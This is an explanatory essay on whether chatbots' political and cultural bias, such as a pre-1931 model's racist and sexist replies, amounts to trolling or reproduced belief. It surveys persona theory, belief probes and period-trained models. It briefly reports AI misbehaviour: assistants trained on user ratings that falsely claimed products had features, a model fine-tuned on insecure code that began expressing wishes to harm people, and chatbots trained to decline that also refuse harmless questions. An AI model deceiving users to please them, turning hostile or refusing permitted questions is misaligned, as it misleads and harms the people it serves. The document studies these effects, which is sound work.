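# Political and Cultural Bias in Chatbots: Trolling or Faithful Reproduction of Held Beliefs?

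## How a chatbot comes to give political answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that write replies to whatever a person types, including questions about politics. Chatbots show political or cultural bias when their replies tend to favour one party, era or group of people over others. Some users complain that a chatbot leans left or right, others that it repeats old prejudices about race or sex. Each of these chatbots runs on a language model, a program that is trained to predict the next piece of text and can then write its own.

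The chatbot talkie, released in 2026, runs on a model trained only on English texts published before 1931. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) reproduces its reply to a user who asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It answered no, on the grounds that the contact would harm the child and that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. Another reply described woman as "inferior to a man intellectually". A reader could take such answers as trolling, meaning statements made to provoke an audience regardless of whether the speaker believes them, since the question about the professor invites an outrageous answer and the chatbot gave one. But many authors before 1931 published these views and meant them, so the reader could also take the answers as repetition of what those authors believed.

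A chatbot's political answer can come from the training text, the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, the instructions of whoever runs the chatbot, or the user's own words. What would count as evidence of trolling or of faithfully reproduced beliefs, which the next section discusses, depends on the answer's source. Whether women should vote is a convenient test question because people once disagreed about it fiercely and now mostly agree.

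### The training text

A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model goes through a huge body of text. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next piece more probable. To write, the model draws a next piece according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model behind talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion pieces of text, according to its makers' announcement, *Introducing talkie*.

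A program must learn a great deal to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a program can continue correctly only if it has learned long multiplication. Similarly, a program needs some model of Barack Obama to predict the rest of one of his speeches, and some model of each person in a web forum quarrel to predict the rest of the quarrel. It does not need to separate true statements from false ones, because a false sentence that many people wrote can still be the correct prediction. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) traces part of the risk of misinformation to this feature of the method.

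*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) analyses 6,531 parliamentary speeches by supporters and opponents of votes for women. A model that has learned to predict those speeches can continue either kind, and will most likely keep to the side taken in its input. For example, if the input is the opening of a speech against votes for women, the most likely continuation is more arguments against them.

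A base model is a model that has been trained on a large body of text but not yet taught to act as an assistant. It has no single author's voice because it had to learn to predict all the authors in that text. Somewhat like a library, it contains many people's views on a subject such as votes for women rather than one opinion of its own.

Training text can still be lopsided. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model built from texts up to that year. Almost 98% of its training text came from one collection of digitised books held by Harvard, and less than half of one percent came from parliamentary debates. Polay and colleagues make a similar complaint about talkie, that the published English record before 1931 comes largely from white, male, elite writers and that digitisation filters it further. When a question gives no hint of who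 should be answering, the mix of the training text strongly influences which answer is most likely.

### Post-training and the persona

A base model given only a question may answer it or continue with five more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers first addressed this by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. Marks and colleagues mention an early version that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Developers now also change the model's parameters in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a base model into a chatbot. They use example answers and ratings to make the replies they prefer more probable.

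A chatbot's answers express a persona, a consistent character with its own tone and opinions. The term is often used loosely, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) first defines it for human writers, as whatever persists across a writer's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona if their character and the situation together predict their behaviour.

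Marks and colleagues argue that a base model learns to simulate many such characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. If that is right, the Assistant has no single source. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes it as assembled from fragments of many speakers and warns that these fragments may carry values the developers never chose. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account covers. In one rival account, the underlying model has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant.

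Post-training can lead a chatbot to report an argument about votes for women instead of making one. A user asked Sparrow, the DeepMind chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), when women got the right to vote. Sparrow replied that it varied by country, with most countries acting in the early twentieth century. When the user asked for the arguments in favour, Sparrow listed some, and the source passage it displayed with them included anti-suffrage rhetoric about how the vote does not clean streets. The base model could presumably have continued that rhetoric at length, but post-training had made a different sort of reply more likely.

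The makers of talkie wanted a period voice, so they taught it to converse from etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides instead of modern conversations. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes a side effect of this choice, from the point of view of a historian who tested talkie before its release. The base model contains plenty of material from the 1920s, but the chat persona seems closer to the late Victorian period, and one of the manuals dates from 1859. When the historian asked talkie "what year is it?" 100 times, the median answer was around 1860. British women had the vote on equal terms with men by 1928, within the period talkie's texts cover. If talkie opposed votes for women, its answer might therefore reflect the manners of 1859 as much as the opinions of 1930.

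Developers and researchers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. This can affect its answers on subjects far removed from those texts. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was fine-tuned to use archaic bird names and then also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. They attribute this to a shift in the model's whole persona, since a person who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Such a model would probably also become less supportive of votes for women, although lists of birds don't mention the subject. Fiction can have a similar effect. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), fine-tuning on stories about human characters gave the Assistant some of those characters' traits.

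### The system prompt and the user's words

Training changes the model's parameters, while the remaining two sources of a political answer change only the text that the model continues.

The operator, meaning the company or person who runs a chatbot, can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. If a museum instructs an ordinary modern chatbot to answer as an anti-suffrage campaigner of 1910, the chatbot will firmly tell visitors who ask that women should not vote. It will stop giving that answer if the museum deletes the instruction. Users can also give a chatbot standing instructions. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a 2023 article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, suggested that people who disliked ChatGPT's politics could set a custom instruction to always answer as a Republican or a Democrat. But such instructions have limits. Res Obscura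 points out that a modern chatbot told to act like Abraham Lincoln picks up some of his diction but remains a product tuned to please people in 2026.

An operator can also screen replies after the model has written them. The talkie team added a second model that flags some messages and hides them behind a button marked "Show it anyway". This screening changes what a user sees first, but not how the chatbot produces its replies.

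A chatbot's answer also depends on how the user words the question. "Should women vote?", "Give me the best case against votes for women" and "Agree or disagree, in one word: women should vote" are three different texts to continue, so they may get three different answers. AI Snake Oil put 62 political statements to ChatGPT. With direct questions, the version running on GPT-4 gave a clear opinion on 8% of them and the older GPT-3.5 on 39%. When the prompt required a choice from a list, both gave an opinion about 80% of the time. The same article discusses an academic paper that had judged an older OpenAI model to be liberal. The paper's prompt asked for the model's own view and then for those of an average Democrat and an average Republican. When a critic, Colin Fraser, swapped the order of the two parties, the model's "own" answers agreed with Republicans most of the time.

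The style of a prompt also affects the answer. Res Obscura found that a poem request worded in modern English produced verse near the 1920s end of talkie's range, while one worded in an eighteenth-century style produced an older style of verse. A user who asks about "the fair sex and the franchise" may unintentionally influence which decade the reply reflects.

### A lean in the model and a lean in the conversation

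These effects fit into one formula. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on steering personas, splits a model's behaviour into the selection of a persona and the realisation of that persona in text. In simplified form, the chance of a given reply is a sum over all the personas the model can express:

P(reply) = Σ P(persona | instructions, conversation) × P(reply | persona, conversation)

The paper uses this to describe behaviour and does not assume that a model has a separate part for each job.

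As a hypothetical example, suppose that a period model, one trained only on texts from before a fixed date, is asked "Should women vote?" with no other context. It gives a weight of 0.7 to characters who oppose the reform and 0.3 to characters who support it. Opponents answer no 90% of the time and supporters 10% of the time, so the chance of a no is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. If the user first pastes in a friendly letter from a suffragist, and this shifts the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the chance of a no falls to 26%, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

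The 66% is roughly what people mean by a lean built into a model, while the conversation caused the drop to 26%. Fine-tuning, by contrast, would change the weights for every user. The built-in lean and the effect of the conversation are hard to separate, since a model needs a prompt before it can answer and no wording is perfectly neutral. The usual remedy is to ask the same question in many ways, in fresh conversations, with the options in different orders. If the answers still consistently support or oppose a policy, that position can reasonably be called the model's stance. In 2023, AI Snake Oil doubted that any reliable method for drawing out a chatbot's opinions existed. That doubt is hard to answer when a result comes from a single prompt, but it is much weaker when the same pattern appears across dozens of rewordings.

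The question about the Black professor called for a parent's personal reply, which narrows down the character who might be speaking. It didn't call for hostility, so most of the hostility probably came from the model, though one reply to one wording isn't enough to be sure.

### What "bias" can mean

People who call a chatbot biased are comparing its answers with a standard, and they often disagree about which standard to use. They are judging only the answer, so a provocation and a sincere opinion are equally biased if they use the same words.

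A chatbot's political answer can be compared with the truth, which works for its factual parts. For example, British women did get the vote on equal terms with men in 1928, and women are not intellectually inferior to men. The comparison works less well for the claim that women should vote, because no record or experiment can confirm it.

The comparison may also be with balance, meaning a fair hearing for each side. AI Snake Oil leaned toward this standard when it argued that a mainstream chatbot should decline to give its opinion on most political questions, though it admitted that chatbots trained to decline also refuse harmless questions. To apply the standard, someone must first decide which questions are still open. Giving equal weight to the cases for and against women's suffrage would seem odd to nearly everyone today, but it might have seemed careful and fair in 1910.

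A third standard is the spread of opinion in some population, such as American adults now or British newspaper readers in 1913. The researcher has to name a group of authors and measure fidelity, which is how closely a model's answers match the views those authors expressed. Much of Polay and colleagues' criticism of talkie concerns fidelity. Its chatbot presents itself as a voice from 1930, but they think the voice is that of a narrow elite. Luo and colleagues claim less for their own model, which they say reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

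Finally, people compare answers with the standards of decency that most readers now hold. By that standard, a model that opposes votes for women is biased, however accurately it reproduces its sources. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, presents the ability to reproduce a period's own moral judgements as a strength of its models, which learn only from texts before set historical dates. Luo and colleagues worry that modern social values may have slipped into their 1913 model along with stray later documents. They consider this hard to detect because somebody has to draw out the particular answers and judge them. If such a model warmly endorses votes for women, the answer could come from those later documents or from the writing of the many people who already held that view in 1913.

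## What would count as trolling and what as a held belief

Scholars define trolling by what a speaker intends, and philosophers usually treat belief as something a mind has. It isn't obvious that a chatbot has intentions or a mind, so neither word is easy to apply to talkie's answer about the Black professor.

### Trolling among people

Hardaker (2010), in *Trolling in asynchronous computer-mediated communication*, based a definition of trolling on how internet users use the word. She searched nine years of posts in an online discussion group about horses and found more than 2,000 uses of "troll" and related words. The recurring themes were deception, aggression, disruption and success. In the resulting definition, a troll poses as a sincere member of the group but aims to cause disruption or conflict for their own amusement. Some trolls in the horse group posed as new owners and asked an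 alarmingly naive question about a sick animal. Members often suspected a trick but felt obliged to answer in case a real horse was sick.

*Internet Trolling* (Munro, 2025) gives a similar account from philosophy. A troll aims to provoke a heated emotional response and wants the target to take the post as an honest contribution. In 2008, for example, trolls posed as child abusers on the message board of Oprah Winfrey's television show. Winfrey read one post out on air as a real threat, and the studio audience gasped. The post also contained in-jokes for a second audience, other trolls, who enjoyed watching people fall for it.

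Munro argues that trolls don't care whether a statement is true or whether they believe it. Trolls who attacked a memorial page for a murdered teenager posted true facts about her school grades and her clothes. Someone who posts antisemitic conspiracy theories to enrage people may also believe them. These posts are trolling because of the rule the speaker follows. We normally expect people to assert things because they know them, but a troll asserts whatever will provoke. Munro compares this to a flatterer who says only what will please. Most of the flatterer's compliments may be true, but a friend who discovered the rule would stop trusting them.

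So even among people, trolling and held belief can overlap. The signs of trolling are an intent to provoke, a false appearance of good faith, and an audience chosen for its likely reaction. Everyday usage is looser. The Conversation's *Online trolling used to be funny* describes how the word's meaning shifted from luring people into pointless discussions towards open abuse. *How do you define troll* quotes a later definition by Hardaker, which covers deliberately antagonistic or offensive behaviour online, typically for amusement, and doesn't mention deception. The narrower sense is more useful here, because people can also be abusive when they sincerely believe what they say.

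Intent is hard to establish even in people. Hardaker found only one poster in the horse group who openly declared an intent to troll, and that poster might have been saving face after being told off. In all other cases, readers had to guess the poster's intent. One member distinguished trolls, who knowingly manipulate the group, from cranks, who seem to believe what they say, but a troll and a crank can write identical posts.

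Intent to provoke is easiest to identify in the people who build or use a chatbot. An operator can build one to cause outrage, and a user can coax a shocking reply out of one to share the screenshot. In cases such as GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, part of the dispute is about who was doing the provoking. Anyone who set out to provoke was trolling, and the chatbot was their instrument. Cases like talkie are harder to judge, because the makers wanted a voice from the past and the hostility was a side effect.

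### Who could hold the belief

The people who wrote the training texts are the safest candidates for who holds the beliefs. They argued for their views, voted on them and raised children by them. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), which tests chatbots through political role-play, takes the position that a model has no beliefs or opinions and only mirrors patterns in human language. On this view, we can learn something about people before 1931 from talkie's answer, much as we can from an old newspaper.

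But nobody before 1931 wrote that answer. The model composed it from patterns across many authors, and the result may match none of them. People also had reasons to publish things they didn't believe. A member of parliament who spoke against votes for women may have been pleasing constituents, and a newspaper editor may have been trying to sell copies. So an answer can be typical of what people published but a poor guide to what they thought.

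One argument against the model itself holding beliefs is that it has little contact with the world. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, accepts that it is natural to say ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper. But a simple chatbot can't look into a pot to see whether there is water in it, and Shanahan takes this inability to check as a reason not to ascribe belief in the full sense. Another common argument is that a language model only predicts the next word, so it cannot really know or believe anything.

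Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this last argument confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success and not for true beliefs, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped. A model might similarly keep track of which sentences are true because that helps it predict text. The question is then whether it has an internal marker for truth that affects what it writes. They propose four standards for such a marker, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

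- *Accuracy.* The marker should be right about most of the settled facts that the model ought to know.
- *Coherence.* It should respect logic and survive rewording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading the marker should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the marker when it writes. If researchers alter the marker from true to false, the answers should change accordingly.

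No single standard is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model treats a sentence as true. The probe had scored over 80% on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It had presumably been detecting some other property that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

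This problem is worse for political opinions. Researchers can test accuracy only on claims with known answers, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude test sentences such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". "Women should vote" would have to be excluded too. They also point out that, on settled questions, "true" and "believed by most Westerners" apply to nearly the same sentences, so researchers might mistake a probe that detects the second for one that detects the first. In a model trained only on texts up to 1913, the marker might track what respectable books of the time asserted. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that, for models trained on specially chosen texts, it may be better to ask whether a belief is reasonable given those texts. That seems a fairer standard for a period model, though they warn that reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

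In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) instead compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre who can play an endless number of characters, and they argue that there is no true voice with its own opinions behind them. Suppose a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup states that France are the world champions. In their view, the chatbot is playing a knowledgeable and honest person from 2018 who would believe this, but it doesn't literally believe it itself. A period model that opposes votes for women could similarly be playing an honest person from 1913.

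The third candidate is the persona. Marks and colleagues argue that it is sensible to ascribe beliefs to the characters in the text a language model writes, although it may be a mistake to ascribe them to the model itself. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which a former colleague asks David for a job reference. David secretly wants the job himself, so he writes a lukewarm reference. Readers have to ascribe beliefs and desires to David to follow the story or predict what he does next. Similarly, if talkie's persona believes that contact with a Black professor would harm a white child, we can guess what it would say about a Black doctor.

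The weakness of this view is that the character may not be settled until the text is written. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't pick one and stick to it. If the user regenerates the reply that reveals the object, the chatbot will sometimes name a different one that also fits its earlier answers. A persona's opinion on votes for women could be equally unsettled until the chatbot replies. But the argument is about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues say it's unclear how well it applies after fine-tuning, which can hold a chatbot to one character much more firmly. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory could further narrow the gap between role-play and the real thing.

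The authors and the persona matter most for telling trolling from belief, since either can be earnest or mocking. The underlying model may well represent Paris as being in France, but it is much less clear that it represents one side of the suffrage debate as correct, since it can continue speeches on both sides. Saying that a chatbot "holds" a political view is therefore best read as a claim that its persona reliably takes the same side, for reasons that fit together, whoever is listening.

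### Indifference to truth

Some philosophers would reject both descriptions. Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech produced without regard for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to avoid it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) lists several scholars who apply this idea to language models, including Sparrow and Flenady, who call AI-generated text "speech indifferent to how things really are". The argument is that neither prediction nor post-training rewards truth as such.

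In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is said without concern for the truth, while hard bullshit also misleads the audience about the speaker's purpose. Trolling resembles hard bullshit because trolls conceal their purpose. But Munro distinguishes trolling from bullshit on the grounds that bullshitters want people to believe them, whereas trolls only want a reaction.

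Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into something measurable. For each of many statements, they recorded two things: the probability p that the model gave to the statement being true when answering a multiple-choice question, and whether it claimed the statement was true when talking to a user, written y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false. Their Bullshit Index is

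BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y. If r is close to +1, the model claims what it privately rates as true, which they count as sincerity. If r is close to −1, it systematically claims the opposite, which they count as lying. The index is near 0 in both cases and near 1 only if the claims have little to do with the private ratings.

They then tested how post-training affects this, using two small Llama models as shopping assistants. Training on user ratings raised the index by about 0.29. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had it in 21% of cases before this training and 85% afterwards. The multiple-choice answers suggested that the model had become less likely to report the facts, but not much worse at identifying them.

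This result is evidence against the claim that language models are indifferent to truth by nature, since the models tracked the facts fairly well before they were trained to please customers. However, the "private" rating is also an answer to a question, so if a persona gives both answers, the index compares two performances rather than a performance with a belief.

In any case, indifference to truth doesn't amount to trolling. When Liang and colleagues tested chatbots on political opinions, the most common fault was vague wording that avoids commitment. It appeared in 36% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% from GPT-4o mini, both released in 2024. These chatbots were closer to Munro's flatterer than to a troll. Frankfurt's charge also fits some kinds of speech better than others. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that we don't expect an apology to track the truth as an assertion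 does, so it makes little sense to condemn an apology for indifference to truth. The same goes for much of what people ask talkie for, such as a poem or a speech in character.

### Answers that are only noise

An answer may also express nobody's view. A single reply can be a fluke, since the model picks its words partly by chance, but other accidents recur. Marks and colleagues describe a version of Claude that, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that this was correct, replied that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself. They suspect a strong tendency to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions.

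A similar habit could produce a "no" to "Should women vote?" without any author, character or provocation behind it. The order of the options can matter just as much. When Colin Fraser swapped two party names, an older model's supposed politics reversed. Much of the measured instability in chatbots' political answers may be noise of this kind, and researchers have to rule out noise before they argue about sincerity.

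### The same sentence from two kinds of author

Suppose that the training text contains several types of author, and that a model works out from the prompt which type is likely to be writing. The earlier formula for personas then applies, with types of author in place of characters:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(author type | prompt) × P(answer | author type, prompt)

An experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss gives this account some support. Researchers trained a chatbot to write insecure computer code in reply to ordinary requests, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a wish to harm people. It didn't do this when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was much the same. Marks and colleagues explain that code with unrequested security holes suggests a malicious or sarcastic writer, while the same code written to order suggests an obedient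 one.

In this invented example, training text comes from two types of author. Earnest authors mean what they write, and provocateurs write to upset people. Corpus A is 95% earnest and 5% provocateur, and corpus B is 20% earnest and 80% provocateur. A researcher trains one model on each corpus and looks for a particular hostile sentence about women voters in the models' output. Assume for now that the mix of authors stays the same whatever the prompt.

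When the question appears to come from a public forum, both types write the hostile sentence 60% of the time. When the prompt asks for an entry in a private diary, earnest authors still write it 55% of the time, but provocateurs have nobody to upset and write it only 10% of the time. For the diary, the two models give:

A: 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 52.75%

B: 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 19%

| Model | Public forum | Private diary |
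|---|---|---|
| A, mostly earnest authors | 60% | 52.75% |
| B, mostly provocateurs | 60% | 19% |

The models' public answers are indistinguishable, however many times the researcher asks, but their diary answers differ. About ten answers in each setting would usually be enough to detect B's drop of 41 points, but the researcher would need around 370 in each to be reasonably sure that A's drop of 7 points was real. A handful of screenshots can therefore reveal a strong reaction to the audience but can't show that a model doesn't react at all.

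The example also shows why a verdict on a model need not apply to each of its answers. When model B writes the hostile sentence in a diary, the earnest authors account for 11 of the 19 percentage points, so that answer is more likely to be earnest than not, even though the model learned mainly from provocateurs.

In practice the mix would not stay fixed, because a prompt meant to reveal who is speaking can partly change it. Provocateurs probably write fewer diaries, so a diary prompt would make an earnest author more likely from the start. If it shifted B's mix to 70% earnest and 30% provocateur, B would give the hostile sentence 41.5% of the time, and the gap between the two models would shrink from about 34 points to 11.

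Model B also fits both descriptions in the original question, because it faithfully reproduces trolling. Most of its authors wrote to provoke in public and mostly dropped the provocations in private, and the model does the same. Showing that an answer matches its sources therefore doesn't establish whether anyone meant it.

### Five tests and their limits

Researchers can test a model in ways that the horse group couldn't test a suspected troll. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model begins every new conversation in the same state, with no memory of the last one, and researchers can inspect its internal activity. They can therefore test five things: whether the model's answers stay the same when a question is reworded, whether they change with the audience, whether they are coherent across topics, whether they can be traced to texts, and whether the model's internal activity shows signs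 of mockery.

A held view should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded. Shanahan and colleagues expect that, if the same reply is generated many times, a chatbot that is making things up will give widely varying answers, while one playing an honest but mistaken person will give much the same answer each time. Khetan and Khetan apply a stricter version by rewording whole scenarios while keeping the people, stakes and choices the same. In the later stages of their role-plays, the scores depended more on wording, so a stance that looks firm in a short exchange may be less firm in a long one. The test is good at exposing noise but cannot show sincerity, because a persona that always mocks is also stable, and so is a habit of answering "no".

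Testing whether answers change with the audience separated models A and B. Shanahan and colleagues describe a similar way to catch a chatbot prompted to play a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to them about different things, so a researcher who plays both buyers can expose the deception. To test a chatbot's answers on votes for women, the researcher could write once as a suffragist, once as an opponent and once as someone keeping a diary. According to Munro, trolls usually pick targets from groups unlike their own, so a trolling chatbot should be harsher towards the suffragist. A chatbot that flatters its users should be gentler with her, and one that firmly holds a view should give everyone much the same answer.

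Earnest people also adjust to their listeners. Someone with a view now considered disgraceful may state it only in private, though in 1913 they could have stated it openly. But privacy doesn't guarantee sincerity. *Incendiary Insincerity* (Arnet, 2026) discusses a leaked group chat for students at a Florida university, started by a local Republican official, that filled with slurs and Nazi jokes. The chat was private, but its members still had an audience to shock or amuse. A diary is better evidence of sincerity than a message to friends, but neither can prove that the writer meant what they wrote.

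Beliefs also tend to come in groups. A person who opposes votes for women because politics belongs to men will probably oppose women judges too, for related reasons. A provocateur can give whatever reason will annoy the current target, whether or not it fits with the others. Coherence across topics is therefore informative, but it depends on how the questions are asked. Within one conversation, a model has its earlier answers in context and can stay consistent with them. In separate conversations, it may produce a different character each time, so the combined answers may look confused even though each character is consistent. Coherence is also weak evidence of sincerity, since a party platform can be coherent when half the people who recite it have doubts, and Hardaker's more skilful trolls kept up a false identity over many posts. People with sincere beliefs also contradict themselves.

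The fourth test is to look for the answer in the training text. If a period model says that voting would harm family life, a historian can check whether authors of the time made that argument, how often, and in what kind of writing. A sermon or a private letter is better evidence of a held belief than a comic magazine. Finding the argument in a passage doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, because the model may have put the answer together from other material. Removing the relevant texts, retraining the model and seeing whether the answer disappears would give stronger evidence, but this is expensive, and outsiders can't do it when a company keeps its training text secret. Even when the source is known, the reader still has to judge whether its author was serious, because a later age might take satire literally.

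Finally, researchers can look for signs of mockery inside the model. Marks and colleagues report that some patterns of internal activity are strong when a model reads sarcastic human writing, and that a chatbot becomes sarcastic when researchers add those patterns. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control other character traits. A strong sarcasm pattern while talkie wrote about the Black professor would be evidence of mockery, and a weak one would be some evidence against it. But researchers choose the label for each pattern, and the label can easily be wrong, as the failed probe for truth shows. Mockery can also be sincere. Munro distinguishes trolling from the sneering tone of politicians who want both to rile up their audience and to be believed, and many people who ridiculed the suffragettes were serious about denying them the vote.

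## What models trained on one period's texts say

Tracing a chatbot's answer to its sources is hard when nobody outside the company knows what text it was trained on. This is easier with a model trained on one period's texts, because its builders choose the texts by date and often publish a list. Such models also raise a new question, which is whether a model can be trolling when it breaks norms that became widespread only after its training texts were written.

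### Building a period model

Builders of these models collect texts whose dates they know, mostly books and newspapers that libraries have scanned, and choose cutoffs for different reasons. Talkie's texts stop at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to then, according to *Introducing talkie*. Luo and colleagues ended TypewriterLM's texts in 1913, the year before the First World War. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (*TIMECAPSULE*, 2026) chose 1875 for their mostly British model because the telephone, practical electric light and the petrol car arrived soon afterwards. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, has versions with cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to the programmers' news site daily.dev. A researcher can put one question to all five and see whether the answer changes as later texts are added.

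Library catalogues often give the wrong date, so model builders also search the texts for signs of later writing. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes such a search for a family of Polish models trained on texts from 1800 to 1918. Kocur searched for words such as "Hitler", which appeared in 331 documents, and "gestapo". Some obvious search terms would have removed genuine old texts. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and a newspaper from 1908 could mention the year 1968 because a loan ran until then. The checks removed 3,733 of about 298,000 documents, including some duplicates.

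Training a model on one period's texts is harder when the texts are undated. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model on classical Chinese written before 1840. The available collections sort books by subject and give at best a dynasty, so Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502–557, because his surname and the dynasty share a character. Most of the resulting collection was written no later than 1644, but twentieth-century material was scattered through it. Given the phrase "The fire-wheel carriage is", which uses an old term for a train, the model continued "what is now called a train".

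Liu then used a modern language model to classify 9,643 of the books from their titles, categories, lengths and opening characters, and dropped those that seemed late or impossible to date. Liu also wrote rules to delete late passages from all the remaining books. A new model trained on these 12,262 books continued the same phrase with "so named because it has the force of fire". Some later material still got through, as it has in most of these projects.

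After filtering, the builders train a model from scratch. Its parameters start as random numbers, so it carries nothing over from modern text. The result is a base model, and TimeCapsule, Wieszcz-XIX and Lüshi-1840 receive no further training.

Teaching a period model to converse risks introducing modern influences. The makers of talkie began with old etiquette and letter-writing manuals, then had a modern chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's replies for how well they followed instructions. Training towards the higher-rated replies raised the average rating from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round used conversations between talkie and another version of Claude. The makers admit that this shapes talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. A smaller, earlier version wrote in listicles after the process.

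Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, allowing each reply in its conversational training to use only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They also took fifteen sample dialogues from British parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the members' own words as the assistant's replies, so these examples trained the model to answer as Victorian politicians had.

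| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion pieces of historical text | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion pieces of English text | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion pieces of English text, mostly books | 1913 |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 136,302 documents, mostly British | 1875 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | up to 349 million | 294,369 Polish documents, mostly issues of periodicals | 1918 |
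| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 12,262 classical Chinese books | 1840 |

### Asking a modern model to play the part

Göttlich and colleagues, who built Ranke-4B, argue that telling an ordinary chatbot to answer as a Victorian, though much cheaper than training a model on period texts, cannot fully remove what the chatbot has learned about later events. They compare it to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget that the Second World War followed. Asking a chatbot to play a newspaper reader of 1913 is therefore a poor way to find out how likely war seemed at the time. The chatbot may avoid mentioning 1914, but it has learned from thousands of books that treat the First World War as the outcome to explain.

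*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) adds that role-play is especially unreliable when knowledge of later events is only indirectly connected to the question. For example, a chatbot playing a banker in 1913 could advise a user against buying Russian railway bonds because of the 1917 revolution. If it didn't mention the revolution, the user couldn't easily tell that the advice relied on later knowledge.

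Kocur measured a simpler kind of failure, using spelling. Before 1918, much Polish print used spellings like "komisya", where the later standard is "komisja". Kocur gave two modern Polish base models a heading that introduced an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper in the spelling of the day. They still used the modern form about 97% and 98% of the time, almost as often as without the heading. Placing four genuine period passages before the prompt worked better, but the modern models still used the modern form 45% and 77% of the time, compared with 3% for the largest Wieszcz-XIX model. Both modern models are small and neither was trained to follow instructions, so a leading chatbot would probably do much better at spelling, but any modern moral assumptions in its answers would be harder to check for.

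Grigorian and Yaghoobian compare this kind of role-play to costume drama, in which characters wear period clothes but have modern attitudes. A modern chatbot playing a Victorian bigot has been trained on many texts that condemn the views it voices, and many that show people outraged by them, so it has the knowledge a troll would need. A period model apparently lacks that knowledge, which matters for judging sincerity.

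### What the models write about Jews, empire and women

Kocur prompted two sizes of Wieszcz-XIX with "The Jewish question in Galicia", which was a common expression in the Polish press. Galicia was a province of Austria-Hungary with a large Jewish population. Both models continued in the style of a newspaper column. The smaller, with 107 million parameters, produced a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The larger, with 349 million, wrote what looks like a sober article on population, but it put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at 700,000 and three lines later wrote that there had once been 82,000 Jews in the whole province.

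The two models had the same training text and the same prompt, yet one wrote an attack and the other a bogus survey. People at the time certainly wrote both kinds of article, but the model probably made up the survey's figures, and it's unlikely that anyone ever believed them. So a continuation can faithfully reproduce how people wrote about a subject without reproducing what they claimed.

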